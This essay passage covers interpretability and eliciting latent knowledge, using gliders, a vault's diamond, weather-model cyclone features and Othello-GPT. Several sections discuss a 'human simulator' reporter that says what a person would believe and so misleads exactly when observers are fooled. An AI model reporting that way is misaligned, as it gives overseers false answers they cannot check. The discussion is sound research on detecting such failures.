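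A Life program satisfies the stronger requirement for cells, because each cell has its own place in memory and a change there affects the neighbouring places at the next step. But one could still interpret every 1 in the program's memory as a dead cell, just as a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if high stands for 0. Checking the program's forecasts against the sensor data rules this interpretation out, because it would make the forecasts wrong almost everywhere.

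This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle for cells, but it doesn't yet cover gliders or diamonds. The program doesn't store either one separately, and neither is mentioned in the forecasts.

### Answers that merely come out true

Training a reporter on labelled cases is like finding an interpretation of a set of sentences in logic. An interpretation pairs each name and predicate in the sentences with something in a collection of objects, and many interpretations usually make all the sentences true. Training searches for an interpretation of the predictor's state under which people's answers are true, and it may find one that nobody intended.

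Suppose that a gold watch lies next to the diamond, and that in every training case the thief takes both or neither. A reporter that pairs the word "diamond" with what the predictor has computed about the watch will get every answer right in training. This reporter mistranslates "diamond", but it is not a human simulator, because it reads its answers off the predictor's state.

More varied training data would separate the diamond from the watch, but some unintended interpretations are harder to exclude. If the predictor also models a guard who watches the screen, the reporter could base its answer about the diamond on the part of the predictor's state that determines whether the guard would think the diamond is there. Its answers would fit every case that people can judge for themselves, but they would be wrong exactly when the guard would be fooled. Such a reporter is a human simulator that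 uses the predictor's model of a person.

The reporter could also learn a procedure instead of a fixed dictionary. It would work out what the teacher would say, then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes it true, and logicians routinely build such interpretations out of numbers. A reporter could build one from the predictor's numbers in the same way. It is doubtful that training would ever produce such a roundabout procedure, but the labels don't rule it out.

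Speakers of either language can correct a translation from Hungarian into English, but only people can correct a reporter, and no one can object on the predictor's behalf. One proposal is to train the reporter on the judgments of experts who study the insides of networks, so that its answers have to depend on what each part does. The experts could also follow a component from its first appearance in training, since the data that produced it are evidence of what it stands for. This proposal is sensible for a trained network but helps less with the plain Life program, because no component of that program has a history that would reveal a glider.

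### Probes that learn random labels

Researchers who study language models ran into the same problem with probes, the small models they train to read a fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, either the network distinguishes them or the probe has learned to do so itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe finds knowledge or supplies it. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict both these labels and the real parts of speech. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called a probe selective if it did much better on the real task than on the random one. The small neural networks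 then popular as probes were not very selective. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activities, were about as good at the real task and much worse at the random one.

For gliders, the lookup table with 512 entries can learn any random selection of 16 arrangements as perfectly as it learns the glider's 16 forms, so its selectivity is zero. The table's success is therefore no evidence that the program treats gliders as a kind, although this doesn't mean that the grid lacks gliders.

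### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, changing a network's activity and testing what the network then does cannot rule out that the translation supplies the knowledge. Chalmers's demand for the right behaviour under changes suggests this kind of test, as an alternative to testing what a probe can read from the network.

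They call the translation an alignment map. It rearranges the activity of a layer into new variables, and one of these is supposed to match a variable in some algorithm. To test the match, one swaps that variable between runs, as with the two gliders, and then reverses the map so that the network can continue. Their theorem says that a map that passes every such test exists for any network and any algorithm, provided that:

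- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all strings of text do;
- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer;
- in every layer, some activity leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network does the task correctly.

Roughly, a layer that keeps all the information about the input uniquely identifies that input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from the layer, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and find an activity that makes the rest of the network produce the required output. The map then does the algorithm's work, using the input that the network passes to it.

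The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one, a small network receives four lists of four numbers and has to determine whether the first two lists match if and only if the last two do. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. With their most complex map, Sutter and colleagues got an untrained network with random weights to behave like this algorithm in over 80% of tests. In trained networks, complex maps worked equally well across layers, while linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. The linear maps alone would have seemed to show where the network stores the comparison.

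They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, and the largest began to get it right only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet complex maps matched randomly initialised models of every size to the algorithm in 100% of tests.

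A table listing what the sensors will show for every starting grid would be far too large to build, but it would make the same forecasts as the Life program. A reporter that had only this table could still work out where the glider is at step 50 by running the rule itself from the starting grid. The translation would then clearly be supplying the answer. The Life program, by contrast, holds the grid at step 50 in its memory, so the reporter only has to check that grid for a pattern.

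Two further results suggest how to tell whether a translation finds the knowledge or supplies it. As the largest Pythia model was trained, simpler and simpler maps became good enough, and the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own success at the task. Sutter and colleagues also tested a complex map on names that were not in its training data. The map failed, although it had passed every earlier test, so it had not found a general way of reading the variable. A check for gliders, by contrast, works on any grid, including grids nobody has examined.

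Limiting what the map can do, as measures of usable information limit what a reader can do, rules out the most extravagant translations. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained for the same matching task. No group of individual units corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but a rotation of the layer's activity was enough to reveal them. This is fairly good evidence that the translation found the variables rather than supplied them, because a rotation cannot compare two lists, so the network must have done the comparing. It is harder to say how much a map may do in general. Sutter and colleagues see no principled answer, since networks may store some facts in ways that no linear map can reach.

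### A carry that the model does not use

Linear maps also carry some risk of supplying the knowledge they appear to find. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers. An obvious hypothesis is that the model has a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into the calculation of 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

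They found a map under which copying the variable usually had this effect. It consisted of a rotation and a linear adjustment of two of the resulting coordinates. But when they plotted what happened at different points in this two-dimensional space, they saw that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and another, at right angles to it, shifted the answer up or down by ten. The map had linked the two directions, so that a difference along the first produced a movement along the second, although the model itself apparently had no such link.

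They then deleted both directions from the model's activity. If the model needed them to carry, its accuracy at addition should have dropped noticeably, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the carry was readable from the original two directions but that the model was not relying on them. It isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

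The same method can produce implausible features. Using another model, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map under which changing the subject of a sentence from "man" to "woman" made a plural verb more likely, as if the model followed a rule that women take "are". English has no such rule, so a model that handles English grammar well would not need one.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between two models under all corresponding changes doesn't necessarily show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. A stricter requirement is that each high-level variable have its own block of low-level variables. This works for the swapped glider, whose direction lay in one known patch of the grid, but not for gliders that may be anywhere, since no fixed block of cells corresponds to them.

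Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property. It must contain information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be able to be wrong. The carry that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found seems to meet the first condition and fail the second. A glider's five cells in the Life program meet the first condition, and they meet the third because they can be wrong if the program's grid differs from the world's. The second condition raises the same dispute as before, about whether the program uses the information that the cells form a glider or only the information about each cell.

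### Patterns that two observers must share

So far, the only way to favour the right translation over the vast number of others has been to restrict what translations may do. A more constructive reply is that some variables stand out because of how the world is arranged, whoever describes it. John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out one version of this idea mathematically.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

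- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine Λ by itself, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can measure the temperature in any small region, and once we know it, knowing the exact motions of molecules in one region doesn't help us predict those in a distant region.

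For a smaller example, suppose that with probability one half a glider crosses sensor A and then, 100 steps later, sensor B, and that otherwise there is no glider. Near each sensor, but out of the glider's path, there is also a block of four live cells with probability one half, independently of everything else. *X*₁ is a snapshot of the cells around A at the time the glider would cross it, and *X*₂ is a snapshot of the cells around B 100 steps later.

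| Candidate for Λ | Are the snapshots independent given Λ? | Does each snapshot determine Λ? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a glider | yes | yes |
| Whether there is a glider, and whether there is a block near A | yes | no, because the snapshot of B doesn't show the block near A |
| Whether there is a block near A | no, because both snapshots depend on the glider | no |
| A constant that is always 1 | no | yes, trivially |

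Only the glider meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent Λ is a function of every other variable that makes the two parts independent. Any such variable must carry all the information the parts share, and that includes Λ, because each part alone contains it. Suppose Bob knows nothing about gliders and explains the link between the snapshots by the state of every cell at step 50. His variable also makes the snapshots independent, so it determines whether there is a glider.

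The converse also holds. Bob can use either snapshot as his variable, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the two independent. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever he chooses, only if she can read it from each snapshot alone.

The conditions seldom hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also show how errors add up. In their worked example, a coin with an unknown bias, every bias being equally likely, is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias then has an average uncertainty about that majority of at most about 0.12 bits.

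A diamond should come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. We can infer the lattice from any few thousand of its atoms, and once we know where the lattice lies, knowing how atoms jiggle at one end of the stone helps us very little in predicting how they jiggle at the other. Christiano and colleagues could only assume that a correct translation exists, but for an object like a diamond, the theorem gives us a reason to expect one.

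The theory of natural latents doesn't account for how hard the translation is to compute. Suppose two copies of a slip of paper, each showing the same 617-digit product of two primes, are in different rooms. Each copy determines the number, and given the number, the smudges on one copy are independent of those on the other, so the number is a natural latent. But the number and its pair of prime factors determine each other, so the pair meets both conditions too. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the number, which can be read directly off the slip, over prime factors that nobody can find.

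Not every concept corresponds to a natural latent. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and for many divisions no variable meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when one does, people who want to communicate still have to work out which word refers to which latent.

### Finding structures without labels

Other researchers have built methods that search a simulation's output for structures that nobody has described. James Crutchfield and his collaborators first developed them for cellular automata, the family of grid worlds that includes Life. Cosma Shalizi and colleagues automated the search in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2006), and Adam Rupe and Crutchfield developed the methods further in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018).

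Their starting point is that influence travels at a limited speed. In Life, a cell's state depends only on the three-by-three square around it one step earlier, and on the five-by-five square two steps earlier. The cells that could have affected a given cell form its past light cone, and the cells it can go on to affect form its future light cone. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the world for a long time and record the past and future light cones of every cell at every step, up to some chosen depth.
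2. For each past cone, count how often each future follows. The future varies even in Life, because it also depends on cells outside the past cone.
3. Put two past cones in the same group if the same futures follow them with the same probabilities. Such a group is called a local causal state.
4. Label every cell at every step with its group, and look for places where the labels depart from the surrounding background.

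Shalizi and colleagues score each cell by how rare its group is, using −log₂ of the group's frequency. If 99.9% of cells belong to the group for empty space, each of those cells scores about 0.001 bits. A cell in a group that occurs once in 100,000 scores about 16.6 bits, so a glider would appear bright against a dark background.

In Life the glider is visible without the method, but in other worlds the method finds things that are hard to see. Under rule 54, the one-dimensional automaton that Finzi and colleagues used, the background is a pattern in which rows with one live cell in every four alternate with rows that have three in every four. Gliders are disturbances in this pattern, and counting live cells would not reveal them. Rupe and Crutchfield define a coherent structure as a lasting, localized departure from the background's regularity. Using this definition, they recovered gliders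 that researchers had already identified in rule 54 by other means.

Rupe, Crutchfield and colleagues later adapted the method to fluids. Velocity and pressure vary continuously, so no two past cones are exactly alike, and the program first has to cluster similar ones. In simulated turbulence, it picked out vortices without a definition of a vortex or any labelled examples.

People still have to choose how deep the cones should be, how similar two cones must be to count as alike, and how long a structure must last. They also have to attach the word "glider" to one of the things the method finds, which in Life would include blocks and many other objects. But pointing at one example requires much less than writing a definition, and far less than the rock's dictionary, in which someone who already knows the answer has to write every entry. ARC's method for finding gliders likewise takes the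 pattern itself from the computation.

These results weaken the suspicion that gliders exist only for someone looking at the grid. Methods of this sort would not find most of the 10¹⁵⁴ kinds that can be defined from nine cells. A translation that follows the patterns they do find adds little except names.

These approaches reveal much less about what a predictor uses. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will often represent natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition, not a proof. The plain Life program has no narrow channel, since it passes the whole grid from each step to the next. The search for coherent structures examines only the history of the grid, not the program that produced it. It would therefore find the same gliders whether the history came from the plain program or from one that keeps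 a register of gliders and moves each as a unit, though only the second program has any step that depends on something being a glider.

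## Weather models and the storms they have no variable for

Anyone who reads a Game of Life program can see whether any of its steps depends on something being a glider. A neural network's steps can't be read this way, so researchers must test by experiment whether it uses a variable for an object. Weather models make a good test case because they learn to predict grids of numbers, while the people who rely on them want to know about storms.

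### A forecast made of grid values

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a model of the same name from the AI company DeepMind. The model covers the globe with a grid of about a million points, a quarter of a degree apart. It predicts hundreds of variables at these points, including pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere, but it has no variable for hurricanes. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours ago to predict the weather six hours from now. Each prediction becomes input for the next, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

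GraphCast moves the data onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes and gives each node a list of 512 numbers. In each of 16 layers, every node updates its list using the lists of the nodes connected to it, some of them far away. A last stage converts the result back to the grid. The model was trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

GraphCast advances the weather six hours at a time, while forecasting programs that solve the equations of physics advance it by minutes, so GraphCast is not strictly a fine-grained simulation. It has to use shortcuts, and Finzi and colleagues' work on cellular automata suggests that some of these might involve objects such as storms.

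Newer systems still forecast values on a grid. Google says its Weather Lab website shows WeatherNext 3's forecasts of temperature, precipitation, wind speed and sea-level pressure. The cyclone tracks on the same site come from another model, WeatherNext Cyclones.

### How a tracker finds a cyclone

To find tropical cyclones, which people call hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific, meteorologists run a separate program over the forecast grids. This program, a tracker, does the reporter's job. TempestExtremes, a common one, works roughly like this:

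1. Find the points where sea-level pressure is lower than at all the neighbouring points.
2. Keep a point only if pressure rises by a set amount in every direction within a set distance, so that a closed contour surrounds it.
3. Keep it only if the air high above it is warmer than the air around. This warm core distinguishes tropical cyclones from most storms at higher latitudes.
4. Link points at successive times that are close enough to belong to one storm.
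5. Keep the resulting track only if it lasts long enough, for example 54 hours, and the wind is strong enough.

The tracker first compares each of a million pressures with its eight neighbours, which takes about 9 million reads, as many as the quick search for gliders on a grid of similar size. Its task is easier than that of a reporter for the SmartVault because it can work from the forecast, which describes the atmosphere. The vault's predictor outputs only a video, which a thief can fake.

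The thresholds in these steps stand in for the missing `convert_pattern`, and people choose them by comparing the tracker's results with recorded storms. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) looks for cyclones in the output of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. The paper first adjusts TempestExtremes on ERA5 to reproduce the summer 2023 storms in IBTrACS, an international archive of cyclone tracks, and then applies the same criteria to FourCastNet's output. Christiano and colleagues would train a reporter in much the same way, on cases with known answers. But a tracker with a handful of thresholds cannot learn what the archive's compilers would conclude, so it cannot become a human simulator.

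The count of storms can depend heavily on details that have nothing to do with the weather. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports what TempestExtremes found in two versions of ERA5, which differ in the method of converting the data to a new grid. It found 65.4 storms per year in one version and 51.0 in the other. The second method adds noise to the pressure field, and the noise can break the closed contour that the tracker requires. The paper also counts storms in the output of two AI models, each of which learned from one of the versions:

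| Model | Storms per year | Compared with the version it learned from | Compared with the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.5 | 60.0 | 8% too few | 18% too many |
| ACE2 | 66.2 | 30% too many | 1% too many |

The paper makes only the first comparison, which is fairer because a model probably learns the noise in its training data. Still, the choice of version determines which model appears to produce a realistic number of storms.

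Trackers also differ in what they look for. *TROPHY* (2023) describes a tracker that uses the shape of the near-surface wind field, and compares its tracks with those of TempestExtremes. *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5* (2026) uses a tracker that also requires a certain humidity high in the atmosphere, and classes storms that fail only this requirement separately, as "hybrid" cyclones. The tracker's score is its hit rate (the share of archived storms it finds) minus its false alarm rate (the share of its tracks that never come within two degrees of an archived storm).

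A score like this measures how well a tracker reproduces the archive, but people dispute whether hybrid storms belong in the archive at all. Exact values for the pressure, wind and humidity at every point would still not settle how many cyclones there were last year. This matters less for predicting whether a major hurricane is about to hit Louisiana, because such a storm passes every test for a cyclone by a wide margin.

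### Features that follow cyclones

The tracker would work equally well on the output of a model that had never formed a variable for a storm. To find out whether GraphCast had formed one, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined the numbers at its nodes with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of directions, or features, and approximates each node's list of numbers as a sum of a few of them:

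**v** ≈ **b** + α₁**w**₁ + α₂**w**₂ + ... + α₄₀₉₆**w**₄₀₉₆

Here **v** is the list of 512 numbers, **b** is a constant, each **w** is a feature and each α is that feature's activation, or strength, at the node. In the version they used most, no more than 32 of the 4,096 activations could be nonzero. The autoencoder learned from about 2.4 billion of these lists, taken from the eighth layer and covering 40 years of weather, without any storm labels.

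They then compared single features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. Their measure was the F1 score, which for a set *A* of nodes that a feature picks out and a set *M* of nodes inside a cyclone is

F1 = 2 × (nodes in both *A* and *M*) / (nodes in *A* + nodes in *M*).

The best feature scored 0.48, and its activation followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021. The best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01, hardly better than chance. A score of 0.48 is better than it may look, because a feature that always covered the whole storm but spread over three times its area would score only 0.5. Marked cyclones took up about one node in 10,000, or four nodes on the whole globe at a typical moment, so an error of a single node lowers the score a lot.

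As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features mostly responded to fixed regions of the globe, so the cyclone feature probably reflects something GraphCast learned. They also found features that track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of the model.

It is less clear that the network has one variable for cyclones. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers, starting each from different random numbers. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, defining each cyclone's area as the region with winds of at least 34 knots. In one autoencoder for the eighth layer, the best feature had a median F1 of 0.512 and the next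 best only 0.203. In the other four for that layer, the best feature scored lower, and in one of them it led the next best by just 0.027.

To measure how widely information about storms was spread across features, the researchers gave each feature a share *p* of the total match with the storms' positions and calculated 1/Σ*p*², which equals *n* if *n* features have equal shares and the rest have none. The result was 18.5 for position and 59.5 for the pattern of pressure around the storm. The features that appear therefore depend partly on the autoencoder, though all five autoencoders had some that followed cyclones.

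Liu and colleagues also compared the best feature in each layer with the cyclone's present position and its position six hours later. From the eighth layer on, the feature matched the later position better. This is consistent with the network moving a storm along, but a feature that responded only to low pressure might shift in the same way, because later layers are closer to the output, which describes the weather six hours later. Liu and colleagues cite *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) for the finding that forecasts decoded from successive layers gradually improve.

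Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that a model has no variable for it. MacMillan and Ouellette found no feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual flow of weather for days; their best score was 0.1. But in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) found a feature in a smaller weather model, SONNY, that was strongest during the European heatwave of June 2019 and closely overlapped the blocking high behind it. Cheon used an autoencoder that could learn a separate response curve for each feature. With a standard autoencoder, the best match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Both autoencoders found a feature within three degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut, so cyclones seem to be easier to detect.

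### Strengthening and weakening a storm from inside

A feature can track storms without influencing the forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette changed the activation of their cyclone feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida. At each of 40 steps, they multiplied the activation by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left everything else at that layer unchanged.

Larger factors produced stronger forecast hurricanes. The factor of 1.5 produced a physically impossible runaway storm, but with the others Ida kept roughly to its path and died out over land. For moderate changes, wind and pressure also kept the balance that physics requires around the eye. This suggests that the feature affects the storm as a whole, though MacMillan and Ouellette point out that later parts of the network may have repaired an unphysical change.

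They also raise the possibility that such a feature merely detects strong rotation. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, give some reason to take this seriously. They worked with two other features from the same kind of autoencoder, one associated with convection (rising moist air) and one with rotation near the surface. In the area around each of seven rapidly intensifying storms, they replaced a feature's activation *f* with

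*f*′ = *f* + (α − 1) × max(*f* − *f*ₙ, 0),

where *f*ₙ is its usual level at that place and season without a storm. If *f* is 5 and *f*ₙ is 2, then α = 0 gives 2, which removes the storm's contribution, and α = 2 gives 8, which doubles it.

Removing the storm's contribution to the convection feature reduced the forecast storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hectopascals of central pressure, and doing the same for the rotation feature reduced it by 3.0. For unrelated features that were active about as often, the median effect was less than 0.1. The effects are modest for storms of this strength, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute them to interfering with the model's features in general.

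The results of amplifying the features were less convincing. GraphCast underestimates the strength of such storms, and amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best amplification strength, α, for each storm in hindsight. When they chose α using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, compared with 6.4 for the unmodified forecast. An ordinary statistical correction reduced it to 2.3.

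They also found a feature that is active at the same mesh nodes whatever the weather. When they rotated all the weather around the globe, the feature stayed in place. Deleting it raised the two-day forecast error for a standard measure of large-scale flow by 19%, while deleting another feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. GraphCast's forecasts therefore depend on a feature that matches nothing known in the atmosphere.

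### A model that learned from cyclone records

Instead of looking for a storm variable in a weather model, developers can train the model to produce one. Google DeepMind (2025) released a system, now called *WeatherNext Cyclones*, that predicts the formation, track, intensity, size and shape of cyclones up to 15 days ahead. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes how it learned from both global weather data and records of past storms, which number nearly 5,000 according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

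The developers first trained the network on weather alone, then used the storm records to train only the part that outputs cyclones, and finally adjusted the whole network. The first two stages resemble the plan for a reporter, which is added to a finished predictor. But the final stage also changes the predictor, so the storm records can affect how it represents the weather.

The system's forecasts of track, intensity and wind radius for storms from 2023 to 2025 were on average as good as those that leading operational models made a day later. The intensity result is the most interesting here, because intensity is hard to read off a coarse grid. In ERA5, the lowest pressures of Gu and Last's seven storms are more than 40 hectopascals above the best measurements. A tracker that takes a storm's strength from the lowest pressure on the grid will therefore underestimate it even if the forecast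 reproduces ERA5 perfectly. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, likewise find that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength.

WeatherNext Cyclones uses data at a resolution of 28 kilometres, about the same as ERA5's. The paper concludes that such coarse data contain more information about intensity than people had recognised. If that is right, the network must have learned a way to translate the grid into intensity that uses more than the lowest pressure and that nobody had written down. Google DeepMind says that how the model does so well at this resolution is an open question.

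The network may supply some of the information itself, from what it has learned about how storms usually develop. It may also learn analysts' habitual errors, because many of the intensities in the archive it learns to match are analysts' estimates from satellite images. A tracker with a few thresholds could hardly learn those errors, but a large network could. It would then be partly a human simulator on intensity, predicting what analysts would estimate rather than how strong the storm is.

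### Four descriptions of a forecast hurricane

Suppose GraphCast forecasts a major hurricane off Louisiana in three days. If knowing a fact means ruling out every alternative, GraphCast knows about the hurricane when all the weather that fits its forecast includes one. It knows the exact intensity less well, because storms of different strengths can look alike on a coarse grid. The features researchers found inside GraphCast don't affect what it knows in this sense, since a physics-based program with the same forecast and no storm feature would know just as much. This sense of knowing is enough for a forecaster who only wants the right warning.

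Those who require a model to contain something that stands for the hurricane would have had no evidence of it in GraphCast before MacMillan and Ouellette found an imperfect candidate. The activation of this feature varies with the strength of the storm. A similar feature that Liu and colleagues found with their own autoencoder was weak early in the life of Hurricane Dorian in 2019, when the archive already listed a cyclone. Researchers have to add a threshold to get a yes or no from such a feature, and on Dretske's account that step classifies the storm. WeatherNext Cyclones is a much better case because it outputs cyclones explicitly, although Dretske would still deny that it has beliefs.

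If ease of extraction is the measure, how well a model knows a storm varies from fact to fact. A tracker can find a hurricane's position in the forecast with a few million reads and a short list of thresholds, so GraphCast knows the position to a high degree. Extracting intensity took a large network and thousands of recorded storms. How easily a reader can find the storm in GraphCast's internal state depends on whether the autoencoder has already extracted features from it, because the right feature gives a rough map of the storm and any one of the 512 original numbers gives almost nothing.

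The interventions matter most to those who say that a predictor knows what its correct predictions depend on. They show that GraphCast's storm forecasts depend on features that track storms, and no one can show a similar dependence for a glider in the plain Life program. But forecasts also depend on the feature tied to the mesh, which tracks nothing in the weather, so dependence alone cannot be enough for knowledge of a fact about the world.

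We don't yet know whether the forecasts depend on the hurricane or only on convection and rotation that happen to occur together, just as we can ask whether the Life program uses the glider or only its cells. Researchers could help answer this for a trained network by deleting every feature that follows cyclones, leaving those for convection and rotation in place, and seeing whether the forecast storm still develops. MacMillan and Ouellette at most halved their cyclone feature, and Gu and Last removed the storm's contribution only from convection and rotation.

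## Whether other trained predictors do without high-level variables

The plain Life program has no variable for gliders because its programmer didn't include one. In a trained network, whether there is a variable for diamonds depends on what training produces. If training always produced variables for the things people ask about, predictors without them would be mostly hypothetical. GraphCast's cyclone features show that networks can form something like these variables, but there are also reasons to expect that training won't always produce them, and some networks appear to predict well without the variable people would expect to find.

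### Too many atoms to follow

A computer making 10¹⁸ updates per second would need about 300 billion years to simulate every atom of a one-carat diamond for one second. A network that predicts what happens in a real vault must therefore leave out nearly all the atoms and use something else instead, most obviously larger units such as crystals, doors and people.

This argument assumes that larger units follow laws of their own, so that one can predict them without going back to the atoms. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tested the assumption on the 256 simplest cellular automata, the single-row family that includes rules 30 and 54. Their procedure was:

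1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a projection *P*, which gives each block a state and merges at least two of the possible blocks into one.
3. Look for a rule *g* that takes the projected row directly to what the projection will be *N* steps later.

If *f* is the original rule and *a* is a row of cells, the projection works only if

*P*(*f*ᴺ(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*)) for every possible row *a*.

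In other words, running the cells and then summarising them must always give the same result as summarising them first and running the summary.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. A live cell is a car, and at each step a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld's projection keeps only the number of cars in each block. The new rule has 27 entries, including these:

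| Block behind | Block itself | Block ahead | The block two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything | full | empty | half full |
| half full | half full | half full | half full |
| half full | half full | full | full |
| full | full | full | full |

These entries describe how traffic jams grow at the back and dissolve at the front. Each update under the new rule covers two cells and two steps, so a program that uses it needs a quarter as many updates. The program predicts without error how crowded each block will be, but it can no longer predict which half of a half-full block contains the car.

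Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata. The remaining 16 include rule 30, on which Finzi and colleagues' language models made no progress. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they only lacked the computing power to find larger blocks that would work. They argue that almost every automaton has a simpler description at a large enough scale.

The larger description can also be much simpler than the original. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if we divide its row into blocks of three cells and record only whether all three are live, the blocks follow rule 128, under which live regions steadily shrink and disappear. A predictor that only had to forecast these blocks could ignore everything that makes rule 146 hard to predict.

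These results make it plausible that a limited predictor would use larger units, but they are less direct evidence that it would use objects. The blocks stay in place, whereas a glider moves across them. Rule 110 has moving patterns whose interactions can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a projection for it that reduced the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 63 states without losing anything that affects the long run, which is still far from a list of moving objects.

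### Units that people have no word for

Limited computing power also doesn't guarantee that the larger units will be ones that people recognise. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection of blocks of up to four cells onto two states (65,534 projections for blocks of four), instead of choosing one that seemed natural. For rule 105, they found that one can divide the row into pairs and record only whether the two cells in each pair match. These records exactly follow a simple law, rule 150. But an empty pair and a full pair both count as matching, and few people would think of a match as a thing in that world.

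Training a network is more like this search than like a person looking for objects, because training rewards whatever predicts well. Christiano and colleagues use large language models to illustrate their worry about messy mismatches. Researchers recognise some structures inside these models but fail to recognise many others. The models may mostly use human concepts that people haven't identified yet. Or some of their computation may be alien to humans and have no short explanation, and this may get worse as the models improve.

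A trained predictor may also drop a fact. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, use causal states, which group whole histories by what follows them, just as local causal states group past light cones. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, so training for prediction does not reward a network for keeping anything more.

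Suppose a fake diamond is so good that the sensors will never show any difference between a vault holding it and a vault holding the real one. The two histories then have the same causal state, so a network could predict the sensor readings perfectly without retaining which history occurred. A simulation of every atom would still contain that information, but the network might not, and then no reporter could extract it.

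### The board behind a list of Othello moves

The best-known evidence that networks do form high-level variables comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing tokens on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must enclose a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the board, but small neural probes could read the contents of each square from its activity. When they altered the activity until the probes indicated a different board, the network's predictions changed towards the moves that were legal on that board.

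Linear probes could not read the colours of the tokens well. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that the network had a simple code for the board, though not the one people had first thought of. Linear probes could read whether each token was "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Colour is harder for a linear probe because it is another exclusive-or, in which a token is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move.

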